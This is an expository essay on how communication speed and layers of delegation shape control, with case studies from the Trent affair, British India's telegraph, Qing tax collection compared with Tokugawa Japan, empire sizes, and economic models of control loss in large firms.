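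The news reached London on 27 November. The cabinet drafted a demand that the Americans release the men and apologise. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, thought the draft too harsh and added that Britain hoped Wilkes had acted without orders, which gave the Americans a way to back down. The demand left on 1 December and reached Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, on 18 December. Abraham Lincoln's government agreed to free the men on 26 December, and London learned of this on 8 January.

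The crisis lasted 61 days. Messages were at sea for about 49 of them, and the two governments had a message in hand to decide on for only about 12.

A common view is that the lack of a transatlantic cable prevented a war. Wilkes's ship reached the American coast on 15 November. With a cable, London would have known by the next day, and its demand might have arrived around 20 November, while American newspapers were celebrating the capture. Instead, Lincoln had another month to consider whether he could fight Britain and the Confederacy at once. This fits Nickles's wider argument that in fast-moving crises, decisions were more likely to be emotional and public opinion often pushed governments towards war.

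But a cable would also have carried calming news. On 30 November William Seward, the American secretary of state, wrote to his minister in London that Wilkes had acted without instructions. The British foreign secretary heard this only on 19 December. By then Britain had begun sending about 11,000 soldiers to Canada, which was expensive and made war easier to start. Had the message crossed in a day, the British might have been less alarmed. Albert's softening of the demand did not depend on slow Atlantic communication, because it happened during four days in London.

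Lyons's handling of the demand also mattered. He had orders to leave Washington if the Americans did not give a satisfactory answer within seven days. He let Seward read the demand informally on 19 December but did not present it officially until the 23rd, which gave Lincoln's cabinet four extra days. With a telegraph link, a minister in London could still have let him wait, but one under pressure from angry newspapers might have told him to hurry.

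The case shows that delay can help when tempers are high and the first reaction is likely to be bad. It is weaker evidence that telegraphs cause wars. In July 1914 governments exchanged telegrams constantly and went to war within two weeks of Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, but their plans for moving armies by rail probably hurried them more than the telegrams did. In 1898 British and French forces met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and their governments settled the dispute peacefully after weeks of telegraphing.

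Fashoda also shows that in a crisis, the first report to arrive by telegraph can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it. General Herbert Kitchener had access to a British telegraph line down the Nile, while Jean-Baptiste Marchand, the French commander, had none. Kitchener reported that Marchand's party was short of supplies and in a hopeless position, which was at least an exaggeration. The French government received this account before it heard from Marchand.

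### Speed and capacity

In 1852, before India had a working telegraph network, Dalhousie complained to his superiors that everything in the world moved faster than it used to except Indian business. Even a measure that everybody supported moved slowly. He blamed distance, but also the number of officials, boards and governments that had to consider each question, and the habit in England of asking for more information.

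He was describing two different delays. If a message takes d days each way and the question waits w days at the centre, the official on the spot gets an answer after

total delay = 2d + w

If a message takes 150 days each way by sailing ship and waits 30 days in London for a reply, the exchange takes 330 days. A cable that takes six hours each way cuts the total to 30.5 days. Nearly all of the remaining delay is the wait in the minister's office, which a faster cable would not shorten.

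The wait depends on how busy the office is. Suppose it can settle 100 questions a day, and that questions arrive at random and vary at random in how long they take. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to answer is

w = 1/(100 − number arriving per day)

If 80 questions arrive a day, the average wait is a twentieth of a day. If 99 arrive, the average wait is a day, which is 20 times as long, although the number of questions has risen by less than a quarter. If 110 arrive, the office never catches up, and after a year it has 3,650 unanswered questions.

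Philip II was in roughly this last position, although his couriers were excellent. Faster couriers would have brought the same papers to his desk sooner, but they might also have brought more of them, because an official who can get an answer in a week has less excuse for deciding alone and less reason to risk his career by doing so. A faster channel can therefore slow decisions at the centre. The high price of telegrams may have protected London from this problem for a while, since few officials would pay four shillings a word to ask about something trivial.

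Foreign ministries hired clerks to deal with the queue of reports. But clerks who summarise reports and draft replies also choose what the minister sees, so the ministry gains capacity by delegating to them work it used to delegate to officials abroad. The clerks are useful because they sit near the minister and can ask what he wants, but they usually know less than those officials about the place they are writing to.

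The telegraph let a minister in London answer simple, urgent questions well, such as whether to send a regiment. It helped less when the answer depended on how a local ruler would take an insult, because a short telegram did not contain the knowledge the minister needed. Commanders sometimes trusted their own knowledge of local conditions over telegraphed instructions. During the Crimean War, Napoleon III repeatedly telegraphed General Pélissier to change his plan, but Pélissier continued the siege of Sevastopol and took the city.

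### The telegraph in the hands of the governed

Cheaper communication also helped the people whom Britain wanted to control. The cables and mail steamers cost more than the government could afford alone, so the companies that ran them had to sell their services to the public. A 16-word telegram within India cost one rupee, which middle-class Indians could afford. The news agency Reuters connected the colonies to London, with little direct contact among the colonies, but within India the post, railways and telegraph connected the provinces to each other.

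Headrick argues that Indians' use of the telegraph undermined British rule. The rebellion of 1857 had stayed mostly in the north, but in 1905 the mail and telegraph spread a protest across the country. It began in Bengal, where newspapers called for a boycott of British goods after the viceroy, Lord Curzon, decided to divide the province. The government had recently cut the price of press telegrams. In 1908 telegraph workers used the telegraph to organise a strike throughout India and Burma. By 1919 the authorities had fined 350 presses and 300 newspapers, but they had too few staff to read everything that Indians printed, and most of those staff were Indians who sympathised with the nationalists.

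The argument probably overstates the telegraph's role. Headrick himself says that the reasons for Indian nationalism, including racial discrimination, mattered as much as the means of spreading it. After two world wars had weakened it, Britain also gave up colonies that had far fewer telegraphs than India. The telegraph let opponents of the government in Calcutta learn that people in Madras opposed it too, but it did not create the disagreement between Indians and their rulers.

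During the Second World War, Mohandas Gandhi's Congress party demanded that the British leave India. The government jailed the party's leaders and censored the press and the telegraph. Congress supporters secretly printed leaflets, sent them by courier and cut the government's telegraph wires. Britain had to use soldiers to control India until the war ended.

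## Taxing and supervising Qing China

The Qing dynasty ruled China from Beijing from 1644 to 1911. By 1850 it governed more than 400 million people, but its taxes took only about 2 percent of what they produced. In *Size and dynastic decline*, the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng (2014) argues that taxes were low because the country was so large. He attributes this effect of size more to delegation than to slow messages, although an urgent report from Shanghai took ten days to reach the capital.

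### What an official could keep

Most of the dynasty's revenue came from land taxes, which county magistrates collected. Each of the roughly 1,500 magistrates had to send a fixed quota to the government and judge every lawsuit in his county. Beijing knew what each county owed but could not keep track of each household. A magistrate who sent his quota on time could therefore collect more and keep the difference. According to Sng (2011), an earlier draft of *Size and Dynastic Decline*, he could, for example, add a tiny amount to every bill or make people pay in copper coins at an exchange rate he set himself.

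Some of what magistrates collected above the quota was legitimate, because the quota did not cover the cost of collection. The Kangxi emperor once said privately that he would call a magistrate honest if the magistrate added no more than 10 percent. But costs, crops and coinage varied between provinces, so the emperor could not easily tell a greedy magistrate from one adapting to local conditions.

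Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, put this principal-agent problem into a model. A district produces Y. The emperor sets a tax rate τ, and the official adds a surcharge rate θ for himself. The emperor audits the district with probability A. An audit catches the official with probability D(θ), which climbs faster and faster as he takes more, and he then pays a fine X. He raises the surcharge until the extra income only just covers the extra risk:

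Y = A × D′(θ) × X

Here D′(θ) is how quickly the chance of detection rises with the surcharge. If audits become rarer, the official takes more before the two sides are equal.

Peasants revolt if the two rates together exceed a limit, r. An official who will move on in three years can ignore that danger, but an emperor who wants his sons to inherit the country cannot. He therefore taxes only what the official has left:

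τ = r − θ

The model assumes that A falls as the realm grows, because a ruler has limited time for audits. The Qing had 56 inspectors in the provinces, about one for every 27 counties. A ruler could hire more, but Sng points out that inspectors need watching too, and a dictator has nobody independent to watch them.

Suppose peasants will pay 20 percent and the fine is 80. An audit catches a surcharge of θ with probability 25θ², so it catches a 10 percent surcharge one time in four. Suppose also that a small realm audits half its districts and a large one audits a tenth.

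| | Output of a district | Surcharge | Tax rate | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small realm | 40 | 2% | 18% | 7.2 |
| Small realm, after growth | 60 | 3% | 17% | 10.2 |
| Large realm | 40 | 10% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Large realm, after growth | 60 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |

The peasants pay 20 percent in every row. When output grows by half, the small realm's revenue rises by 42 percent, but the large realm's falls by a quarter because its officials now take 9 from each district instead of 4. The amount they take grows with the square of output, so the cost exponent is 2 if N stands for output instead of people.

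The result depends on the fine staying at 80. If it rose in line with output, the surcharge rate would not change and growth would always help the emperor. Sng argues that the fine does not rise this way because audits sometimes accuse honest officials, and heavier punishments would drive them out of the service. As the population grows, each official's workload grows too, and the emperor has to become more lenient to keep the honest ones. The Qing were lenient in practice. Between 1736 and 1795 they impeached over 400 officials for corruption and prosecuted very few, though some of the accused may have escaped prosecution because they had powerful friends.

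### Taxes and magistrates from 1685 to 1850

To compare revenue over time, Sng calculates how much of the population it could have fed and clothed.

| Year | Share of the population that tax revenue could support |
|---|---|
| 1685 | 9.6% |
| 1724 | 7.7% |
| 1753 | 5.4% |
| 1791 | 4.1% |
| 1848 | 2.3% |

The number of counties hardly changed, so the average magistrate was responsible for slightly over 100,000 people in 1700 and nearly 300,000 in 1850.

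Population growth alone would have caused much of the fall in tax per head. If China had 150 million people in 1685 and 410 million in 1848, the 1685 revenue would have supported only 3.5 percent of the later population. Inflation further reduced the real value of tax per head for much of the eighteenth century, because the land tax was a fixed sum of silver per plot.

The court seems to have been trying to keep the real tax burden down, rather than letting it fall through neglect. When prices later fell, which made the fixed tax heavier, the court waived or exempted about 14 percent of the land tax in 1812 and again in 1848. Bad harvests could also explain some of this relief.

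As a separate test, Sng compared prefectures at different distances from Beijing. In 1820, those farther away paid less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, even allowing for population density. He repeated the calculation with distances from Kaifeng and Nanjing, which had been capitals under earlier dynasties, and found little or no effect. He concludes that the Qing had not simply inherited the pattern. But Beijing had also been the capital for most of the preceding Ming dynasty, and the Qing took over many Ming tax quotas, so part of the pattern may be older than the Qing.

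In the sixth century, China's three rival states had about 2,300 counties between them. Less than fifty years later, the Sui dynasty had reunited the country and governed much the same land and people with 1,255. Sng's model predicts such a drop when a ruler's realm is larger, though the rival states may also have needed more officials because they were preparing to fight each other.

### The shogun's smaller domain

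Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1600–1868) had a rice economy similar to China's and had borrowed many administrative ideas from China. The shogun directly governed only about 15 percent of Japan's farmland. Some 260 lords ran the rest and kept the taxes they collected, so Sng and Moriguchi treat Japan as a league of small dictatorships. China proper, the 18 provinces where about 98 percent of the Qing emperor's subjects lived, was almost 90 times the size of the shogun's own domain.

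| | Qing China | Shogun's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Magistrates | about 1,500 | 40 to 50 |
| People per magistrate | 100,000 in 1700, 300,000 in 1850 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Levels of government | four | two |
| State revenue shortly before 1840, as a share of income | 2% at most | over 15% |

Rulers in both Japan and China invited complaints about officials. The shogun set up petition boxes in 1720, investigated every petition and punished people who made false claims. Two Qing emperors also encouraged petitions, but received so many that they soon changed their minds. Some people with grievances killed themselves outside the palace gates to get the emperor's attention.

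Sng and Moriguchi also compare coinage, transport, the running of towns, forest protection and famine relief. They find that the shogun was better able to provide these public goods, and for longer. In their model, a ruler who expects little future revenue from a district has less reason to protect it from disaster. But much of the revenue from Japan's high taxes went to stipends for the samurai, a hereditary warrior class, rather than to public goods.

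The comparison deals well with one rival explanation, that China taxed lightly because it had no serious wars to pay for. Japan had two centuries of peace and still taxed heavily, while China had enemies in Inner Asia. Tax rates within Japan fit the size explanation too. The official rate averaged 34 percent in the shogun's domain, but was 40 percent in the smaller domain of Choshu and 50 to 55 percent in Aizu. (These rates overstate what people paid, because of how the lords assessed harvests.)

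The evidence on growth is weaker. Japan's population rose from 12 million in 1600 to 30 million in the early 1700s and then stayed there. The shogun's revenue followed much the same pattern, so we don't know whether it would have kept rising if the population had tripled as China's did. Japan also taxed whole villages and made each village's households jointly responsible, which gave officials fewer chances to cheat individuals. China had tried this under the Ming, but the system broke down as families moved to the frontier and left their neighbours to cover their obligations.

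The model's biggest difficulty is how much it implies Chinese officials stole. It assumes that peasants in both countries would tolerate the same total burden. In Japan, bribes in ordinary cases came to between 1 and 1.6 percent of output, and taxes and bribes together took around 17 percent. China's official taxes were about 2 percent, so its officials would have had to take about another 15 percent of output.

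Estimates of what magistrates took vary widely. Sng cites the historian Chung-li Chang, who thought an average magistrate made 30,000 taels of silver a year beyond his legal income. For all 1,500 magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels, more than the tax silver that reached the state. But a person needed about 6.8 taels a year to live, so 45 million taels was less than 2 percent of what 400 million people needed. In one recorded case, the magistrate's underlings kept 40 percent of the extra silver. If that was typical, magistrates and their underlings together took less than 3 percent of what the population needed.

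Another estimate, by Ni and Van, puts corruption at over 20 percent of farm output. This implies that Chinese peasants paid even more than Japanese ones, and that the emperor had good reason to fear raising taxes. Chang's figure implies that they paid about 5 percent, in which case he could have raised taxes considerably. Sng's explanation works only if corruption was much closer to the higher estimate.

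### Ideology, promises and marriages

In *The Ideological Foundations of Qing Taxation* (2023), the legal scholar Taisu Zhang attributes the Qing's low taxes to ideology. The Ming dynasty raised its land tax several times and then fell to a peasant rebellion in 1644. Qing officials concluded that higher land taxes cause revolts. They refused to raise the tax or carry out a national land survey, so they had little evidence that could have changed their minds. A survey might have shown how much more the countryside could afford.

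Sng had already replied to an earlier version of this idea. He argues that the average tax burden was not extreme even after the Ming increases, but the poor paid far more than their share. A modest increase could ruin them, so the Qing had practical reasons to be cautious about raising taxes. Surveys were risky for the same reason. When the Yongzheng emperor made officials compete to report new farmland, they invented some, and peasants had to pay tax on land that did not exist.

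Japan's rulers were also Confucian but taxed heavily, which is evidence against the idea that Confucian benevolence in general keeps taxes low. Zhang's argument is still consistent with the Japanese case, because the Japanese had not watched the Ming fall and had no reason to draw the same lesson. After 1850, the Qing raised far more money from trade but mostly left the land tax alone. Zhang's account of an ideology about farmers explains this well. Sng can also explain it, because customs houses at a few dozen ports are easier to supervise than tax collection in 1,500 counties.

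Size alone does not easily explain taxation under the Song dynasty (960–1279). At its height the dynasty ruled perhaps three quarters as much land as China proper, yet most historians think it taxed a much larger share of output than the Qing did. It also had strong enemies on its northern border, so war probably mattered more in China than the comparison with Japan suggests.

Ma and Rubin's *Paradox of Power* attributes Qing China's low taxes and weak monitoring of officials to the emperor's absolute power. Nothing stopped him from confiscating an official's savings, so officials would not have believed a promise of high pay. He did better to pay low wages, collect low taxes and let officials keep whatever else they could get. In this account, he deliberately avoided building a better monitoring system because the closest he could come to promising not to take officials' money was to be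 unable to see it. But a small absolutist state should have the same problem, and Japan's shogun collected high taxes.

*The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), by the political scientist Yuhua Wang, links the strength of the state to the marriage ties of elite families. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), great families lived in the capital and married across the country. They wanted a strong state to protect their scattered relatives, but they were also united enough to threaten the emperor. From the Song onwards, elite families increasingly married locally and looked after their own relatives. The state became weaker because these families had less use for a strong central government, but emperors became safer because the families were too divided to overthrow them.

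This fits how local taxes worked. In northern Jiangsu in the 1840s, ordinary households paid 6,000 to 16,000 copper coins for each measure of rice they owed, while powerful ones paid the market price of 2,000 to 3,000. Sng explains that magistrates left powerful families alone because those families could complain to Beijing. But Wang's account does not explain why there were fewer counties farther from Beijing, or why the Sui needed only half as many as the three states before them.

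The empire's size probably explains why it was hard for the Qing to collect much more land tax without ruining the poor. Zhang's account better explains why the tax stayed frozen for so long, even as the population tripled. The Qing could have experimented with small increases in the counties near Beijing, where supervision was easiest, but they hardly tried.

### Large countries and long-lived empires

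The pattern also appears outside China. In *Country size and the rule of law*, Olsson and Hansson (2011) found that countries with more territory tend to have a weaker rule of law, using a sample that Sng describes as 127 former colonies. They suggest that courts and honest administration spread imperfectly from the capital, which resembles Sng's argument. But they also think that large territories tend to contain resources worth stealing and to be less open to trade. A country could have both problems even if its ruler supervised every official perfectly.

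The capital's location may be more informative, since moving it changes distances without changing how much oil or gold a country has. *Country Size and the Rule of Law* (Olsson and Hansson, 2006), an earlier version of the study, found that it matters whether the capital is central. According to Sng, the rule of law tends to be weaker where it is not. Sng and Moriguchi also cite research showing that American states with isolated capitals have more corruption. Voters and newspapers may watch politicians less closely when they work far away, since slow messages can't be the reason in a country with telephones. Canada and Australia, both former colonies, are among the largest countries and have a strong rule of law, so larger countries have at most a tendency toward a weaker one.

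Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the areas of large states on historical maps covering 5,000 years. Until about 600 BC, the largest state usually covered between 0.3 and 1 percent of the world's dry land, excluding Antarctica. After that, it never covered less than 2 percent. The Mongol Empire reached about 18 percent around 1300, and the British Empire reached over a quarter around 1920. Taagepera links the jump around 600 BC to better ways of governing from a distance, such as Persia's relay stations and, a few centuries later, China's practice of giving each province three officials who watched one another.

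These larger states lasted about as long as smaller ones. Among 78 states that had run their full course, the median spent 130 years at more than half its greatest size, with no trend over five millennia and no apparent link to size. States that expanded slowly lasted somewhat longer, but the correlation was weak. *Empires*, by Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), puts the figure for the top empires at about 180 years, again with no trend. Taagepera's list is incomplete. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) points out that it relied on research from the 1970s and earlier, and that later scholars added empires it had missed, such as the Gupta in India and Axum in East Africa.

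Control costs may rise with an empire's size even though size is not linked to how long empires last. Rulers usually stop expanding when the next province would cost more than it is worth, so a small empire with poor roads and a large one with good roads may both be near their limits. In that case, better administration would make empires larger but no safer.

### Holding on by governing less

By Taagepera's measure, which counts the time an empire stays above half its greatest size, the Qing lasted from the 1660s until 1912, about twice as long as the median empire. Their territory reached 14.7 million square kilometres around 1790, but less than a third of that was China proper. Elsewhere they ruled largely through Mongol princes, Tibetan clergy and Muslim headmen instead of trying to run each district from Beijing.

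Qing rulers governed China proper more directly, but limited what they tried to do. The emperor appointed every official down to the county magistrate and reviewed all death sentences. Families and local notables handled much of everyday government, settling disputes and enforcing agreements. A busy county might have 800 lawsuits a year, and formal hearings resolved only about a third of them. When cases piled up, the government banned the people who helped others to sue, instead of appointing more judges.

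Governing less therefore seems to be a large part of why the dynasty lasted. Low taxes gave most people less reason to rebel, and local elites had less reason to want a different ruler. It also helped that no neighbour was strong enough to conquer China for most of this period.

But the state lost the ability to handle sudden trouble. The southern province of Guangdong had about one soldier for every 96 people in the 1760s and one for every 312 around 1820, although the earlier population count probably missed many people. During the Opium War of 1839–42, the Daoguang emperor began sending troops home to save money before he had made peace with Britain. Major revolts started in places where the government had always had little presence, including Taiwan in 1786 and the highlands of central China in 1796. The Taiping Rebellion, which began in the southern hills in 1850, nearly destroyed the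 dynasty.

The court survived by giving the provinces more power. Governors raised their own armies, and provinces kept the taxes that remained after they sent Beijing a fixed sum. In Sng's model, each governor became the ruler of a smaller realm, with officials he could watch more closely. The provincial armies defeated the Taiping, and some governors cut what peasants paid without reducing the state's income.

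This made it harder for China to copy Japan, which built a strong central government after 1868. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2016) argues that Western threats pushed small states to centralise but placed conflicting demands on large ones. Beijing needed a national army and budget to resist foreigners, but also strong provinces to keep order. In late 1911 most of the provinces of China proper, which already had their own soldiers and tax collectors, declared independence within about two months.

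## Layers of management in large firms

The Qing emperor ruled his subjects through four levels of government and saw little of what happened at the bottom. A large company also has levels, but its head office can telephone any of them, check the takings every evening and dismiss a manager the same day. Companies can therefore be used to test how much delegation costs when messages are fast and nobody in the chain commands an army. Their accounts also make the costs easier to measure.

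### What each layer loses

In a lecture to the American Economic Association, published in 1966, Boulding said that the heads of large, authoritarian organizations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds", and that this might be the main reason growth eventually stops being worthwhile. The American economist Oliver Williamson (1967) turned the remark into a model in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote his argument at length and extend it in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*.

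Williamson started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites, though the participants were often satisfied that they had left out nothing important. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing. The first drawing was an owl and the last was recognisably a cat. Companies send reports up and instructions down a similar chain. Williamson added that something would be lost even if every message arrived intact, because a chief who was already fully occupied could learn about new parts of the firm only by learning less about the old ones.

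Suppose every superior directs s people and a fraction a of the superior's intention survives each layer. With L layers below the top,

workers = s^L

output = (as)^L

The unit of output is what one worker would produce by doing exactly what the chief wanted. The losses multiply because managers can pass on only what reached them. If 90 percent of an instruction survives the first layer and 95 percent of that survives the second, 85.5 percent remains after both.

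A firm with a span of seven and five layers has 7^5 = 16,807 workers. If a = 0.9, only 0.9^5, or 59 percent, of the chief's intention reaches them, so they produce as much as about 9,900 workers would without any loss.

To see how output changes with size, let N be the number of workers. The number of layers is then ln N / ln s, and substituting this into the formula for output gives

output = N^(1 + ln a / ln s)

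In the example, output grows as the workforce to the power 0.946. The workforce therefore has to grow as output to the power 1.057, so the cost exponent b is 1.057 if output measures the size of the domain. Producing ten times the output takes about 11.4 times the workers.

| Fraction surviving each layer (a) | Span (s) | Output exponent | Workers needed for ten times the output | Share of intention reaching a million workers |
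|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.946 | 11.4 times | 47% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.973 | 10.7 times | 69% |
| 0.99 | 7 | 0.995 | 10.1 times | 93% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.997 | 10.1 times | 97% |

Clearer communication helps much more than wider spans. Raising the span from 7 to 50 halves the shortfall in the exponent, while raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it to about a tenth. To get the same reduction from wider spans alone, a firm would have to give each superior more than 700 million subordinates.

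Wider spans can also reduce *a*, because a superior with 50 subordinates has less time to explain things to each of them. Williamson allowed for this in a version of the model where *a* depends on the span. In the example, if *a* fell below about 0.81, the firm would lose more by moving to a span of 50 than it gained from having fewer layers.

### When another layer stops paying

Let m be the value of one unit of output after paying for materials, and let w be the wage bill per worker, including a share of the managers' pay. Profit is

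m(as)^L − w × s^L

Williamson assumed that managers in each layer earn β times as much as the people in the layer below. If workers at the bottom earn w₀ and each manager supervises s people, the wage bill per bottom-level worker, w, is approximately w₀ × s/(s − β). With a span of seven and managers who earn 50 percent more than the people below them, management adds about 27 percent to the wage bill.

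Wages grow by a factor of s with each new layer, but output grows only by a factor of as, so as long as a is below 1, wages eventually catch up. Profit is greatest where

a^L = w / (m × output exponent)

Suppose m is 2 and w is 1, with a = 0.9 and a span of seven as before. The formula gives 6.05 layers, so the best whole number of layers is six, which gives the firm 117,649 workers. With a seventh layer, the firm would have 823,543 workers and too little output to pay them.

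This limit depends heavily on the assumed values. If m is 1.5 instead of 2, the most profitable firm has three layers and 343 workers. If a is 0.99, it has 68 layers and would need far more workers than there are people. A span of 50 with a = 0.9 gives six layers and 15.6 billion workers, which also exceeds the world's population. The model always limits a firm's profitable size when a is constant and below 1, but the limit matters in practice only if control loss is fairly large or profit margins are thin. Nobody has measured the value of a accurately enough to say where the limit lies for a real firm.

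At Williamson's "optimum", the firm has 117,649 workers and makes a profit of about 7,400, whereas seven independent firms with 16,807 workers each would together make about 21,300 if prices stayed the same. An owner who only wanted money would break the firm up. Owners don't do this more often because size brings savings that the model leaves out. A carmaker that sells twice as many cars, for example, can spread the cost of designing them over twice as many customers. These economies of scale do not have to be large. In the numerical example, control loss no longer limits the firm's size if each doubling of the workforce raises output per worker by 3.8 percent for other reasons.

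Splitting an empire into seven might make its people richer, but the ruler, unlike this owner, would then govern only one seventh of it.

Walmart employs around two million people. If each manager supervised seven people and a tenth of every message were lost at each layer, less than half of a message from head office would reach the shops, and a rival with shorter chains of command should be able to beat Walmart. Either its managers lose much less than that, or most of what happens in its shops does not depend on new instructions from head office.

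### Checking the work and repeating the message

Williamson treated a, the fraction of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's objectives, as a given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, asked how employees would behave under different kinds of supervision. Control loss may limit the size of the firm if employees know when someone is watching them, but the number of layers sets no limit if they cannot tell.

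A supervisor with seven workers can watch each of them for a seventh of the day. If the workers know when he is coming and work only then, the seven of them together do one person's work. If supervisors behave the same way towards their own bosses, then at every layer the share of the day each person works (a) is one seventh and the number of people under each boss (s) is seven, so a × s = 1. The firm can then add any number of layers without producing more than one honest worker would.

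If the supervisor arrives at random, a large enough penalty makes up for rare checks, as with the trials of Spanish officials. Here the penalty has to exceed seven times what a day's idling is worth to the worker. The same calculation applies to the supervisor and to the supervisor's boss. The temptation at each layer depends on the span and the penalty, not on the number of layers above.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this reply, saying that it rests on "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Even if the reply's mathematics is sound, the reply answers only part of Williamson's argument. Random checks give people a reason to work hard, but they do not help an honest manager who has misunderstood an order. Williamson thought control loss would exist even if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing.

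Checks on effort also do not show what a manager could have achieved. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, studied an owner who knows less than the managers about what the firm can do. A manager can claim a target is harder to meet than it is and keep part of the difference. The owner can recover some of this money by paying the manager less than the full value of extra output, but then the firm produces too little. These losses grow with the length of the hierarchy and limit the size of the firm. The emperor had the same difficulty with a magistrate who said his county was poor.

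Sending a message twice is the obvious remedy for honest mistakes. The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that with good monitoring, errors need not build up along the chain, so a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. This seems too strong, because people can use what they already know to correct a message. A warehouse manager who receives an order for 10,000 left boots can guess that it is wrong and ask. Likewise, a chief who gets reports from both the factory and the accountants can compare them, much as the Spanish crown compared the letters of its viceroys and judges. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses Williamson's model to simulate remedies of this sort, including a second chain of command, for organizations with 3 to 11 levels.

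Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that loss of control is a bigger problem than Williamson supposed, because it gets worse over time. In their simulation, a boss asks a perfectly honest worker for information, gives orders based on the answer, and then uses what she has learned to decide what to ask next. Each step introduces small errors. If she becomes slightly misinformed, she asks slightly worse questions and receives less useful answers. They ran the simulation ten times for 100 rounds of decisions. In eight runs control collapsed suddenly and never recovered, and the same happened in the other two when they ran the simulation for longer.

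The result depends heavily on how fast the quality of the answers falls as the quality of the questions falls. In an earlier version of the model, the two fell in proportion, and control wavered but did not collapse. It collapsed only when the quality of the answers fell faster, in line with the quality of the questions raised to the power 1.2. The paper defends this change with experiments showing that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. That is reasonable, but the experiments do not establish the figure of 1.2. The boss in the model also depends on a single worker for nearly everything she knows. A real boss can look at the bank balance, read customers' complaints or walk round the factory, and any of these might correct her before the errors compounded. The paper acknowledges that the model is only support for a conjecture, not proof.

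### Passing up only the hard problems

In Williamson's firm, every task depends on an instruction passed down from the top. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, instead described a firm where workers learn to solve common problems themselves and take the rest to a manager, who solves most of those and passes the hardest ones further up. The firm has layers because it would be wasteful to teach every worker how to solve rare problems.

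The span of control follows from how often people ask for help and how long it takes. If h is the share of a manager's day that one question uses up, and each worker asks q questions a day, then

s = 1/(hq)

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves 80 percent of them alone, so q is 0.2. If a question takes a quarter of a manager's day, a manager can answer four a day and serve 20 workers. If managers also solve 80 percent of the questions they receive, each sends 0.8 questions a day upward, and a superior can serve five managers. The firm then needs one manager per 20 workers at the first level, one per 100 at the second, and one per 500 at the third. However many levels the firm has, its managers never exceed 6.25 percent of the number of workers.

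The chief in this example gets four questions a day whether the firm has a thousand workers or a million. A larger firm has more layers, but problems move up only a quarter of a layer on average, because workers handle four out of five themselves. Management cost per worker therefore levels off as the firm grows, and the cost exponent b is close to 1.

The spans in the example are wider at the bottom than above. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* derives the same pattern in a different way. In its model, the firm minimises the sum of managers' wages and the cost of slow decisions, and spans should be wider at lower levels. If only speed mattered, they would be equal at every level.

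Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, use data on American lawyers' earnings and on who works with whom to estimate the value of this division of labour. They conclude that hierarchy raises the industry's output by at least 30 percent. The figure comes from fitting a model in which hierarchies are useful, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. It also may not apply to large firms, because law offices are small and a partner can usually tell whether an associate's contract is any good.

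Garicano's model depends on workers who know when they need help and want to solve the problem. A worker who is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help, and neither does a tax collector who would rather keep the money, so the model suits an engineering firm better than a tax office. It is also of little use for explaining what happens when a chief wants everyone to start doing something new. That instruction has to pass down through every layer, so Williamson's multiplication applies again.

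### Software and networks in factories

In Garicano's model, a tool that helps workers find answers reduces q, the number of questions they ask. In the example, if workers can solve 90 percent of their problems instead of 80, the manager's span doubles to 40 and workers make more of the decisions.

Easier communication reduces h instead. If a question takes an eighth of the manager's day, the span could also double to 40. But because asking takes less time, the firm may spend less on training and let workers ask more often. If they solve only 60 percent of their problems, the span returns to 20 and managers make twice as many of the decisions. Easier communication should therefore move decisions upward, but its effect on spans is uncertain.

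Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, tested how the two technologies affect manufacturing plants in America and Europe. They illustrate the difference with ambassadors, who lost decisions to their ministries when communication became easier, and nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor because information is easier to get.

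The study's largest sample has 950 plants, with an average of 250 employees each. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and assigned tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. The researchers matched the answers to a commercial survey of the software and data lines each firm used.

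Two of the technologies supply information. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software combines a firm's records of orders, stocks, production and staff, and mainly helps plant managers. Software for computer-aided design and manufacturing helps workers on the factory floor. The third technology, the internal network or intranet, connects plants with one another and with headquarters.

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more freedom from headquarters in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, and less freedom, by almost the same amount, in firms with an intranet. Design and manufacturing software was associated with more freedom for workers and more direct reports for plant managers. Workers also had less freedom in firms with an intranet, but this difference could be due to chance.

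The most persuasive part of the study is that its estimates for ERP and intranets have opposite signs. Both technologies should have given local managers more freedom if computers simply helped plants to coordinate, or less if computers simply let headquarters see more. It is also hard to think of a hidden difference between firms that would produce both results.

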